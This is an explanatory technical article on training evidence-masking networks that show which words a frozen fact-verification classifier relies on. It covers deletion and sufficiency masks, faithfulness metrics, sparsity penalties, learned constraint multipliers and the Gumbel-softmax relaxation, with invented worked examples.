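# Learned evidence masks for fact-verification classifiers: Gumbel-softmax training, sparsity penalties and what the masks show

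## What a fact-verification classifier does and what an evidence mask shows

Fact verification is the task of checking a written statement, the *claim*, against a text, the *evidence*, which is usually a sentence or two from a source such as Wikipedia. A program that does this, here called a *verifier*, takes the claim and the evidence as input and outputs one of three *verdicts*: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not settle the matter (*not enough information*, or NEI). The verifiers discussed here are neural-network classifiers, and they give no reasons for their verdicts. One way to look for the reasons is to use an *evidence mask*, which hides some of the evidence words, and check whether the verifier gives the same verdict on the remaining words.

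Verifiers learn from labelled examples, and *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a collection of 185,445 claims that researchers have used to train them ever since. The workshop series around the task reached its eighth edition in 2025 (*The Eighth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop*). Annotators took sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and used them to write short claims, each about a single fact. They then altered the claims, for example by negating them or swapping one entity for another. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence gave each claim a verdict and marked the sentences that justified it. They were to choose NEI (not enough info) unless the evidence clearly supported or refuted the claim. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian",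 because a person can hold two citizenships.

In FEVER, NEI claims have no marked evidence, so anyone training a verifier has to choose sentences to pair with them. Thorne and colleagues used either a sentence from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim or a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia. A verifier trained this way learns NEI from complete sentences about something else. It is never trained on a relevant sentence with words missing, which is what a mask produces.

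### A frozen verifier and a separate masker

Before a network can process text, software splits the text into *tokens* (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each token with its *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the token. Hiding a token means replacing its embedding with that of a placeholder that stands for no particular word. A mask is a list with one number per evidence token, 1 if the token is hidden and 0 if it is kept.

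TokenMasker, a program that Shah, Schuster and Barzilay released, comes with an example in which the claim is "Eddie Vedder sings" and the evidence is "He is known for his powerful baritone vocals". The program hides "his", "baritone" and "vocals", leaving "He is known for ___ powerful ___ ___". The evidence has nine tokens, counting the full stop, and the mask is 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 0, where 1 marks a hidden token. A reader can't tell from the remaining words whether he sings.

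The program belongs to a project with a practical aim. Shah, Schuster and Barzilay (2019), in *Automatic Fact-Guided Sentence Modification*, wanted to update Wikipedia sentences that a newer claim contradicts, and for that they first had to remove the contradicting words and leave the rest alone. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a verifier on supported, refuted and NEI pairs, taking a random sentence from near the decisive one as the evidence for NEI.
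2. They froze it, meaning that its weights no longer changed.
3. They trained a second network, the *masker*, which takes in both the claim and the evidence and outputs, for each evidence token, a probability of hiding it.
4. After training, they rounded these probabilities to 0 or 1 to get the mask.

The masker leaves the claim unmasked but takes it as an input, because the evidence words that need masking depend on the claim. For example, "powerful" can stay when the claim is that Vedder sings, but it would matter if the claim were that he has a powerful voice. People don't need to label which words to mask. The masker learns from the frozen verifier, through a loss that rewards an NEI verdict and penalizes each hidden word.

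The verifier stays frozen while the masker trains, so the same function gives the verdicts on the original and the masked evidence. Any difference between the two verdicts comes from the missing words. If the verifier kept learning alongside the masker, it could adapt to the gaps, and the mask would describe the adapted classifier instead of the original one.

### Which words change the verdict, and which words are enough

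The Vedder mask is a *deletion mask*, meaning that hiding its words turns the verdict into NEI. A *sufficiency mask* instead hides nearly everything and leaves visible only a small set of words that preserve the verdict. The words a deletion mask hides can differ from the words a sufficiency mask leaves visible. If a sentence states the decisive fact twice, the deletion mask has to hide both statements, but the sufficiency mask can leave just one visible.

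Suppose the evidence for the same claim is the invented sentence "He is a singer known for his vocals", and the verifier outputs "supported" whenever "singer" or "vocals" is visible and NEI otherwise.

| Hidden words | Verdict |
|---|---|
| none | supported |
| "singer" | supported |
| "vocals" | supported |
| "singer" and "vocals" | NEI |
| all except "singer" | supported |
| all except "vocals" | supported |

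The smallest deletion mask has to hide two words, while a sufficiency mask needs to keep only one, and either of two words works equally well. Hiding the words one at a time would never change the verifier's output, so someone who tested it that way might conclude that the verifier ignores the evidence.

The imbalance can also be reversed. Suppose the claim is "Eddie Vedder has a powerful voice" and the evidence is "He is known for his powerful vocals". If the verifier needs both "powerful" and "vocals", hiding either word gives NEI, but a sufficient mask must keep both.

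In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) found the same effect in images. For a photograph of several seals, the smallest region sufficient for a confident classification was a small part of one seal's face, including whiskers, which the classifier labeled "seal" with over 90% confidence. The smallest region whose removal prevented that classification was much larger because it had to cover all the seals.

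The two kinds of answer are exactly related. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define a sufficient set as a set of input features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and a contrastive set as one whose features, if free to vary, can change the prediction. Either kind of set is minimal if removing any feature would make it lose that property. Every minimal sufficient set shares at least one feature with every minimal contrastive set, and would no longer do so if any of its features were removed. The same holds with the roles reversed. In the invented example, the only minimal contrastive set is "singer" with "vocals", so the minimal sufficient sets are "singer" alone and "vocals" alone, as in the table.

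Their definitions let a freed feature take any value, whereas a mask only replaces a word with a blank. The relation still holds if each token has only two possible values, itself or the blank, but then "sufficient" has to mean that the verdict stays the same no matter which other words are hidden. An ordinary sufficiency mask meets a weaker condition, because it is tested only with all the other words hidden at once. Restoring one of them, such as "never", may well change the verdict.

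An editor who has to remove everything in a sentence that contradicts a new claim needs the deletion mask. If the sentence states the contradicted fact twice, a sufficiency mask could leave the second statement in place. The sufficiency mask is the better choice for finding out how little evidence the verifier needs to classify a claim as supported.

### Faithful masks and plausible masks

The words a mask selects are offered as a *rationale*, an explanation of the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *plausible* explanations, which convince people, from *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also consider perfect faithfulness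 unattainable and prefer to measure it by degrees.

The usual measurements come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, FEVER among them, in which people have marked the words or sentences that justify each answer. Plausibility is agreement with those marks. For faithfulness there are two scores, both based on the probability that the classifier gives to its original verdict:

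- *comprehensiveness* = probability on the full text − probability with the rationale removed
- *sufficiency* = probability on the full text − probability on the rationale alone

High comprehensiveness is good and, confusingly, so is low sufficiency. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate-speech detection, still uses both scores. They are versions of the deletion and sufficiency questions based on probabilities, so they can disagree about the same rationale. For example, "singer" could be the rationale in the sentence with "singer" and "vocals". If the probability of "supported" is the same whenever either word is visible, the sufficiency score is zero, which is excellent, and the comprehensiveness score is also zero, which is poor. The rationale's only fault is that "vocals" would work equally well. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) adds that sufficiency is useful for ranking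 explanation methods, but a high or low score is hard to interpret on its own.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. On a dataset of questions about medical trials, DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by attention, the weights that a network assigns to its inputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human marks, attention scored 0.506 and a random ranking scored 0.014. However, removing the top-ranked words changed the classifier's probability about as little as removing random words did (comprehensiveness of −0.002 against −0.001). The classifier was weak, and DeYoung and colleagues note that weak classifiers show small differences on these scores anyway, so the result does not show that attention is unfaithful in general.

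The opposite case arises when the classifier is wrong, or right for bad reasons. Shah and colleagues report that FEVER claims contain give-away phrases that let a model identify many false claims without any evidence. If a classifier had learned only to spot these phrases, a faithful explanation would say that no evidence word matters. A reader who saw that the evidence plainly refutes the claim would find this explanation absurd, but it would accurately describe how the classifier reached its verdict.

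In the Vedder example, most people would pick "vocals", perhaps with "baritone", but few would pick "his". The mask may include "his" because the verifier uses the word, or because the masker hid it unnecessarily. The printed example cannot show which. It would help to run the verifier again with "his" restored and the other two words still hidden. If the verdict is still NEI, hiding "his" was not necessary for that verdict. Whether people would pick the same words does not show whether the verifier uses them.

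### Why not try every mask?

In principle, one could find the smallest mask that works without a masker, by running the frozen verifier on every possible mask. Each token is either hidden or kept, so evidence of *l* tokens has 2^*l* masks. The nine tokens about Eddie Vedder have only 512 masks, but 20 tokens have 1,048,576 and 40 tokens have about 1.1 trillion. FEVER's training set has 109,810 supported and refuted claims, so a full search at 20 evidence tokens per claim would take roughly 115 billion runs of the verifier.

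This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a search can start with the smallest masks and stop at the first one that works. There are only 1,350 ways to hide one, two or three of 20 tokens. But long evidence that repeats its facts needs large deletion masks, and there are already 768,211 ways to hide one to six of 30 tokens.

Shah and colleagues tried a search that took less computation, to help with training. They parsed each sentence and tested only unbroken phrases of two to ten words, one phrase at a time. The search found a working deletion mask for 38% of the supported and refuted pairs in the training set. It could not have found the Vedder mask, which skips "powerful" and so does not cover an unbroken phrase.

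Training a masker takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each new pair of claim and evidence needs only one *forward pass*, a single run of the network from input to output. Dabkowski and Gal, who had earlier trained a masker for fixed image classifiers, say that optimising a separate mask for each image takes more than 100 iterations per image, whereas their masker could process over a hundred images per second. They also found that the trained masker produced better masks. Optimising a mask for one image tends to exploit quirks of that image. Such tricks are harder to learn when a network has to produce masks for 250,000 images, though they concede that a network could still learn them in theory.

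Unlike a search, the masker does not guarantee that its output will change the verdict or be no larger than necessary. Running the verifier once more shows whether the verdict changes, but completely ruling out a smaller mask still requires a search.

### Select, then predict

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that TokenMasker draws on earlier work in which one network learns to choose words for another. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks on beer reviews. A *generator* selected a few words from the review, such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" for a beer's look, and an *encoder* predicted the rating from those words alone. The generator had no labels showing which words to select; training only required the selection to be short, to form coherent phrases and to be enough for an accurate rating. To measure plausibility, they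 checked the selections for appearance against about 1,000 annotated reviews and found that 96% of the selected words were in sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model.

Lei and colleagues trained the two networks together, which is the important difference from training a masker for a frozen verifier. Their predictor receives only the selected words, so it can't have used any others, and DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat such systems as faithful by construction. But the generator has read the whole text, and *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes how this can go wrong. The generator might select the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one, and the predictor, trained alongside it, would learn to infer the label from the word's position. The selection would be as short as possible and perfectly sufficient,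 but it would explain nothing, because the generator would have classified the text itself and encoded the label in the position of the selected word.

A frozen verifier cannot learn a code of this kind because its weights do not change. This approach can also explain an existing classifier, whereas the method of Lei and colleagues requires building a new one. Unlike their predictor, however, the frozen verifier was not trained on fragments, so an input made up of "He is known for", a gap, "powerful" and two more gaps may be the first text of its kind that it has classified.

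## The training objective: change the verdict while hiding few words

Training a deletion masker means balancing two requirements: the verdict has to become NEI, and most of the evidence has to stay visible. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, state this as a constrained problem. For evidence of *n* tokens and a mask *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ of zeros and ones:

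- minimise *m*₁ + … + *m*ₙ
- subject to the condition that the verifier's verdict on the claim and the masked evidence is NEI.

The solution is the mask that produces NEI while hiding the fewest tokens. The verifier's confidence doesn't matter, so a mask that brings the probability of NEI to 51% satisfies the condition as well as one that brings it to 99%.

A network can't learn from this condition directly. Most small changes to a mask leave the verdict as it was, so they give no hint of which words to hide next. Schuster and colleagues therefore minimise a sum, which Shah and colleagues had already used for TokenMasker:

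loss = −log *p*(NEI | claim, masked evidence) + (λ/*n*) · (*m*₁ + … + *m*ₙ)

The first term is zero when the verifier assigns NEI a probability of one and 0.69 when that probability is one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is a weight λ times the share of tokens hidden. Without the penalty, hiding the whole sentence would give a low loss, because a verifier with no evidence should output NEI.

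### A worked example

In the Vedder sentence, TokenMasker hides three of the nine tokens ("his", "baritone" and "vocals"). The probabilities below are invented.

| Hidden | *p*(NEI) | −log *p*(NEI) | Share hidden | Loss at λ = 0.4 | Loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| three tokens | 0.85 | 0.16 | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| everything | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

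The three-token mask has the lowest loss at λ = 0.4, but hiding all nine tokens does at λ = 0.1. Hiding nine tokens instead of three lowers the first term by 0.11 and raises the penalty by two thirds of λ, so hiding everything gives the lowest loss whenever λ is below about 0.17. Hiding nothing gives the lowest loss once λ exceeds about 8.5.

In the constrained problem, hiding everything is never optimal, because the three-token mask also produces NEI and hides fewer tokens. It can be optimal under the sum, which keeps rewarding extra confidence after the verdict has changed.

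### How a frozen verifier can train a masker

During training, the mask values can lie between 0 and 1, and Shah and colleagues replace each token's embedding *x*ᵢ with the mixture (1 − *m*ᵢ)·*x*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ·*b*, where *b* is the embedding of the placeholder. A small increase in *m*ᵢ moves the mixture slightly towards *b*. *Backpropagation*, the standard procedure for calculating how each number inside a network affects its loss, gives the effect of that movement on −log *p*(NEI).

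Although the verifier's weights are frozen, the gradient still passes back through them to the mask values, and from there to the masker's weights.

The penalty adds the same amount, λ/*n*, to the gradient for every token. Training therefore raises *m*ᵢ if hiding token *i* increases log *p*(NEI) at a rate greater than λ/*n*, and lowers it otherwise. With λ = 0.4 and nine tokens, the threshold is 0.044. If three tokens are hidden and *p*(NEI) is 0.85, hiding a fourth lowers the loss only if it raises the probability above 0.89. In a sentence of 40 tokens, the threshold is 0.01, and a rise to just under 0.86 would be enough. The same λ therefore discourages unnecessary hiding less in long sentences.

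These gradients can also be misleading early in training. In the sentence "He is a singer known for his vocals", hiding only "singer" or only "vocals" does not help change the verdict, so while both are visible, only the penalty affects them, and it favours keeping both visible. This may partly explain why Shah and colleagues' masker collapsed to hiding nothing at λ = 0.5, far below the 8.5 in the worked example. That example compares finished masks and does not account for whether training can reach them.

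### The loss for a sufficiency mask

A sufficiency mask needs the opposite penalty, a charge for each token that stays visible. It also needs a different target. A deletion masker always aims for NEI, whereas here the target is whatever the verifier output on the full evidence:

loss = difference between the outputs on full and masked evidence + (λ/*n*) · ((1 − *m*₁) + … + (1 − *m*ₙ))

One way to measure the difference is *cross-entropy*, the sum over the three verdicts of each verdict's probability on the full evidence times −log of its probability on the masked evidence. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, use the closely related *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* to explain frozen text classifiers. KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on the model's output for the full text. That term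 is constant when the model is frozen, so the two measures give the masker the same gradients.

*Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification* (Si, Zhu and Zhou, 2023) instead uses the distance between the *logits*, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, on the full evidence and those on the masked evidence. Suppose that the logits for supported, refuted and NEI are 8, 0 and 0 on the full evidence and 4, 0 and 0 on the masked evidence. The probability of "supported" falls only from 0.999 to 0.965, and the cross-entropy is about 0.04, but the distance between the logits is 4. This stricter objective requires the masker to preserve the verifier's confidence even where the probabilities barely change, so the masker will probably keep more words.

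Si and colleagues freeze their verifier, but their loss adds three terms to the distance and the penalty. The first makes the word and sentence masks agree, the second pulls the sentence mask towards sentences that people marked as evidence, and the third pulls the word mask towards the scores of a different explanation method. A word may therefore stay visible because of the human labels or the other method, even if the verifier makes little use of it.

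The masker's training target should be the verifier's own output, not the correct answer. If a frozen verifier wrongly outputs "supported", training the masker on correct answers would teach it to find words that make the verifier output "refuted", and those words could not explain the mistake. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) uses the correct answer, but it trains the classifier together with the word selector, so both have to learn the task.

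### What each penalty rewards

The share of hidden tokens is one of several possible penalties. The table shows the values of five penalties, before weighting, for five masks on the Vedder sentence. Penalties that need a target length use three hidden tokens.

| Mask | Mean mask value | Non-zero values | Squared distance from target | Share above target | Changes between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
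| nothing hidden | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| "his", "baritone", "vocals" | 0.33 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| the same plus "powerful" | 0.44 | 4 | 1 | 0.11 | 2 |
| every token one-third hidden | 0.33 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| everything hidden | 1 | 9 | 36 | 0.67 | 0 |

The deletion loss above uses the mean mask value as its penalty. The fourth row shows a weakness of this choice, which is that hiding every token by a third adds the same penalty as hiding three tokens completely. If such a partial mask gave a high *p*(NEI), the loss would be low, but rounding would turn every value to 0 and restore the whole sentence.

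Counting the non-zero values removes this loophole, because a slightly hidden token adds as much to the penalty as a fully hidden one. The count, known as the *L0 norm*, jumps from one whole number to the next, so it gives no usable gradient. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) therefore makes the mask random and penalises the expected count, which is the sum over all tokens of the probability that the mask value is not exactly zero. This sum changes smoothly with the masker's weights. The method requires random mask values, or *gates*, that have some probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. For a sufficiency mask, the count covers every token that is not completely hidden. De Cao and colleagues point out that even a faint trace of a word may leak information to the classifier. If the gates can only be 0 or 1, the expected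 count is *n* times the expected mean, so the two penalties are equivalent.

Dai and Goebel penalize the squared distance from a target length. On film reviews of 256 tokens, they aim to keep 10%, or about 26 tokens. They round the mask to zeros and ones before computing the penalty, which rules out the blurred mask in the table. Their penalty makes length easy to control, but it also applies to masks that are too short. If two words are enough to classify a review, the selector is still penalized for leaving out the other 24 or so.

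*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) avoids this by penalizing only the share of tokens above the target, so it doesn't reward finding a two-word rationale when the target allows three. *CREST* (2023) goes further and uses a rationale extractor, SPECTRA, that sets a hard limit. SPECTRA takes a budget *B* and never selects more than *B* times *n* tokens, rounded up. With a budget of 0.3, it could select at most three of the nine Vedder tokens.

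The last column of the table is a contiguity term, which Lei and colleagues added to their length penalty to obtain phrases instead of scattered words. It adds a penalty for each switch between hidden and visible tokens. The Vedder mask has four switches, because "powerful" is visible between hidden words. Hiding "powerful" as well would reduce them to two. At λ = 0.4 the extra hidden word adds 0.044 to the loss, so if the penalty per switch is more than 0.022, the loss is lower with "powerful" hidden, even if hiding it has no effect on the verdict. When Bastings and colleagues reimplemented Lei and colleagues' method, they set the penalty per switch to twice the penalty per selected word, which is four times the threshold here. A contiguity term makes rationales easier to read, but some of the words in them may be there only to fill gaps.

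### A prior on how much to keep

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, derive their penalty from information theory. The *information bottleneck* principle asks for a compressed version of the input that carries as little information as possible about the input and as much as possible about the answer. In their version, the compressed input is a selection of whole sentences. A network gives each sentence *j* a probability θⱼ of being kept, and a fixed number π, the *prior*, is the share of sentences that a rationale should contain. The penalty is a weight β times the sum over all sentences of

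θⱼ log(θⱼ/π) + (1 − θⱼ) log((1 − θⱼ)/(1 − π))

This is the KL divergence between the network's probability and the prior. It is zero if θⱼ equals π and positive otherwise. With π = 0.2, the penalty is 1.61 for keeping a sentence with certainty and 0.22 for dropping one with certainty. For a text of five sentences, keeping one and dropping four gives a penalty of 2.50, whereas giving each sentence a 20% chance gives none, although both keep one sentence on average. The penalty therefore depends on how far the probabilities depart from the prior, not directly on how many sentences are kept, and a departure is worthwhile only if it improves predictions enough to offset the penalty.

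Paranjape and colleagues trained the classifier together with the selector rather than explaining a frozen verifier. On FEVER and other datasets, they compared their prior with a penalty that applies only above the target and with an ordinary L0 penalty. The FEVER scores for correct verdicts were close, at 84.7 with the prior, 83.3 with the above-target penalty, 83.1 with L0 and 82.8 with no penalty. A classifier that read the full text scored 89.5. Overlap with the sentences people had marked was also similar, at 45.5 with the prior, 44.9 with the above-target penalty and 44.0 with L0.

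The prior had a clearer advantage in controlling length:

| Dataset | Target share | Kept with the prior | Kept with a charge above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 21% | 17% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 25% | 26% | 11% |
| Movies (film reviews) | 40% | 42% | 38% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 20% | 22% | 4% |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Random sampling could explain why the average mask length ended up so far below the target, even though the penalty is zero below it. If the average were exactly on the target, many sampled masks would be longer and would be penalized, while the shorter ones would earn no offsetting reward, so training would push the average down.

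Paranjape and colleagues suggest that the prior also lets the number of sentences kept adapt to each text, whereas a norm encourages the same number for every text. On FEVER, the number did vary more with the prior (a variance of 1.24, against 0.94 with the norm). But to compare the methods fairly, they kept the same fixed share of every text at test time, so the verdict scores can't show whether varying the number helps.

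When π, the target share of text to keep, was also learned during training, the system kept 98% of the FEVER sentences, because raising the target removes the penalty for exceeding it just as well as shortening the rationale does. Researchers therefore have to set the target themselves, for example from the share of text that human annotators mark.

### One λ for every sentence

In the deletion loss, λ is an exchange rate between confidence in NEI and hidden words, and every pair of claim and evidence gets the same rate. The rate that suits one pair can be wrong for another. Here are two invented pairs, each with nine evidence tokens:

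| | *p*(NEI), nothing hidden | *p*(NEI), smallest mask that gives NEI | *p*(NEI), everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.05 | 0.60 (three hidden) | 0.95 |
| Pair B | 0.40 | 0.55 (five hidden) | 0.60 |

For pair A, the three-token mask has a lower loss than hiding everything only if λ is above 0.69. For pair B, the five-token mask has a lower loss than hiding nothing only if λ is below 0.57. No value of λ therefore produces both masks, although both are solutions to the constrained problem. A masker that minimized the loss at λ = 0.6 would hide all of A, which is too much, and none of B, which leaves the verdict unchanged.

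Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally against fixed penalty weights. They say a weight sets a trade-off rather than a level, so finding the weight that gives a particular level takes trial and error, with a full training run for each trial. In their example, it took seven runs to get a network with about half its parameters switched off.

Sometimes no weight works. Their example is to minimise cos *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* no higher than 0.5. The answer is *x* = π/6, but for any value of *c*, the weighted sum cos *x* + *c*·sin *x* is lowest at one end of the range.

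The same thing can happen with masks. Suppose that *p*(NEI) is 0.45 with nothing hidden, 0.51 with two of nine tokens hidden and 0.95 with three. The constrained solution is the two-token mask. It has a lower loss than hiding nothing only if λ is below 0.56, and a lower loss than the three-token mask only if λ is above 5.6, so no value of λ makes it the minimum. This failure is less serious than the problem with pairs A and B, and arguably harmless, since many people would gladly hide one more word for a much clearer verdict.

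### Learning the weight from a constraint

The alternative is to state the required level and let the training adjust the weight. De Cao and colleagues do this for sufficiency masks. They minimise the expected number of visible tokens under the condition that the KL divergence between the outputs on the full and the masked text stays below a margin. Their loss is

number of visible tokens + λ · (divergence − margin)

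Here λ multiplies the divergence and not the length, so a larger λ leaves more words visible. The masker's weights change so as to lower this loss, while λ, now called a *multiplier*, changes so as to raise it. After each batch of examples, a basic version of the update is:

new λ = old λ + step size × (divergence − margin), or zero if that is negative

De Cao and colleagues use a margin of 0.5 for sentiment classification and a step size of 0.1. With these values, a divergence of 1.5 would raise λ by 0.1, and a divergence of 0.2 would lower it by 0.03. Ramirez and colleagues note that a step size of zero gives a fixed weight.

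The margin can be converted into a verdict probability in advance. If a verifier is almost certain of its verdict on the full evidence, a divergence of 0.5 means that the verdict's probability has dropped to 0.61. At a divergence of 1, the margin that De Cao and colleagues used for question answering, it would be 0.37, low enough for another verdict to be more probable. For a deletion masker, the corresponding condition would be −log *p*(NEI) ≤ 0.69, which makes NEI at least as probable as the other two verdicts together.

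Bastings and colleagues apply the multiplier to the length instead. They set the share of words to select, and training adjusts the multiplier until the selector reaches that share. On beer reviews, the selector reached exactly the percentages they set. The choice between the two designs depends on whether one would rather allow longer rationales for difficult texts, by limiting the divergence, or accept worse predictions to keep the rationales at a target length.

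A learned multiplier does not fully solve the problem of pairs A and B. De Cao and colleagues state their condition for every text, but their loss has a single λ for the whole dataset. This λ responds to the divergence across many texts, so slack on some can offset large violations on others. A separate multiplier for each training pair would be closer to the original problem, but a new pair would have none. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data.

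The method is also not always stable. When Bastings and colleagues tried it with masks of pure zeros and ones, the selector sometimes chose every word. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) reports that the theoretical advantages of learned multipliers had not materialised in deep image networks, and that simple quadratic penalties had worked better in one case. One difficulty is that the multiplier accumulates past violations, so it can grow much larger than necessary early in training, when almost every mask violates the condition. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) resets the multiplier to avoid this and reports reliable control of sparsity across many networks and datasets, though it removed parts of the networks rather than words from their input.

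## Gumbel-softmax, hard concrete gates and temperature schedules

Training a masker on these losses requires mask values that can change by small amounts, but a finished mask contains only zeros and ones, and backpropagation cannot pass a gradient through a yes-or-no choice. The usual solution is to train with the *Gumbel-softmax relaxation*, a smooth, random approximation of that choice, and to use zeros and ones afterwards.

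### Why a hard choice blocks the gradient

For each evidence token, the masker outputs a *logit* *a*, which can be any real number. The *sigmoid* function, σ(*a*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)), converts it into the probability of hiding the token. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 1 gives 0.73.

Suppose the rule is to hide every token whose logit *a* is above zero. If "vocals" has a logit of 0.4, raising it to 0.5 doesn't change the mask, the verdict or the loss, so the gradient is zero. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) point out in *The Concrete Distribution* that the derivative of such a choice is zero everywhere except where the choice flips, where it is undefined. Hiding each token at random with probability σ(*a*) doesn't help, because the result is still a 0 or a 1, and a tiny change in *a* almost never alters it.

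Systems that select whole sentences have the same problem. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced *CHEF*, a dataset of 10,000 real-world Chinese claims. They note that if a fact-checking system selects evidence and then classifies the claim in a separate step, the selector can't learn from the verdicts, so they also built a system that trains both steps together.

### REINFORCE and its noise

One way around the problem is to try random masks and reinforce the choices that go with a low loss. This is the *score-function estimator*, better known as REINFORCE, and Lei and colleagues used it to train their generator. For each token, it estimates the gradient of the expected loss as

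loss × (*m* − σ(*a*))

where *m* is the 0 or 1 drawn for that token. Averaged over many masks, this equals the exact gradient. It needs only the value of the loss, so it works even with a verifier whose internal gradients are unavailable.

But a single mask gives a poor estimate. Suppose "known" has no effect on the verdict in the Vedder sentence, and training is just starting, so every token has a 0.5 probability of being hidden. If a random mask leaves "vocals" visible, the loss might be 3.00. The estimate for "known" is then 3.00 × 0.5 = 1.5 if the mask hides it and −1.5 if not. The estimates average out to the correct value, which is zero if we ignore the sparsity penalty, but each update still moves the logit of "known" by an amount that depends on whether "vocals" was hidden.

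Subtracting a typical loss, called a *baseline*, makes these errors smaller. If the typical loss is 2.00, the estimates for "known" become 0.5 and −0.5. The baseline can't fully remove the noise from the other tokens. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the estimator's variance grows in proportion to the number of random choices. A gradient that passes back through the verifier avoids this problem, because it reaches each token separately and is zero for a token that doesn't affect the verifier's output.

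### From the Gumbel-max trick to a smooth choice

Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues proposed the relaxation independently in the same month. The second group called it the *concrete distribution*, short for "continuous relaxation of discrete". Both start from the *Gumbel-max trick*, a way to choose among options with given probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on:

1. For each option *i*, draw a number *u*ᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute *g*ᵢ = −ln(−ln *u*ᵢ), which is called Gumbel noise.
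2. Add the noise to the logarithm of the option's probability, giving ln πᵢ + *g*ᵢ.
3. Choose the option with the largest sum. Option *i* wins with a probability of exactly πᵢ.

The randomness now comes from numbers that don't depend on the masker, which only shifts the sums. The third step still blocks the gradient, so the relaxation replaces it with a *softmax*, which gives each option a share of the choice:

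share of option *i* = exp((ln πᵢ + *g*ᵢ)/τ) / sum over all options *j* of exp((ln πⱼ + *g*ⱼ)/τ)

The *temperature* τ is a positive number. When it is close to zero, the largest sum gets a share of nearly 1 and the others get nearly 0, as in the hard choice. At a high temperature, the shares are almost equal.

A mask has only two options per token, hide (1) and keep (0), so dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator gives

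share of "hide" = σ((ln π₁ − ln π₀ + *g*₁ − *g*₀)/τ)

The difference ln π₁ − ln π₀ is the logit *a*. The difference between two Gumbel numbers follows a *logistic* distribution, and ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)), with a single uniform *u*, has the same distribution. The relaxed mask value is therefore

*z* = σ((*a* + ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)))/τ)

Rounding *z* gives back the original random choice, because *z* is above 0.5 exactly when *u* is above 1 − σ(*a*). This happens with probability σ(*a*) at every temperature.

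### One token at three temperatures

For a token with *a* = 1 and a draw of *u* = 0.3, the noise is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847, so the sum is 0.153. The sum is only just positive because *u* is close to 0.27, below which the token would have been dropped. The gradient of *z* with respect to *a* is *z*(1 − *z*)/τ.

| τ | *z* at *u* = 0.3 | Gradient at *u* = 0.3 | Gradient at *u* = 0.7 | Average gradient over all *u* | Standard deviation |
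|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.249 | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.466 | 0.0000001 | 0.196 | 0.54 |

The last two columns can be interpreted by treating the mask value as the loss. The correct gradient is then the rate at which the probability of hiding rises with *a*, which is 0.197. At τ = 0.1 the average gradient is almost exactly right, but individual draws are nearly useless because most give a gradient close to zero and a few give a very large one. At τ = 5 all draws agree closely, but their gradients are only a quarter of the correct value. Jang and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which lowering the temperature reduces the gradient's bias but increases its variance.

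A larger learning rate would fix a bias that only affected the gradient's scale, but the verifier's gradient also depends on the blended embedding it receives, which is a more serious problem. At τ = 5, 90% of the draws for this token lie between 0.40 and 0.69, so the gradient measures how the verifier responds to half-hidden words. That response might have little to do with its response to a missing word, in which case even the sign of the gradient could be wrong.

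### The straight-through version

The *straight-through* version of the relaxation rounds *z* to 0 or 1 before the verifier receives the mask, but computes the gradient as if *z* had not been rounded. In the example, *z* is above 0.5 at all three temperatures, so the token is always completely hidden. The gradient of the mask value is still 0.050, 0.249 or 1.466, depending on the temperature.

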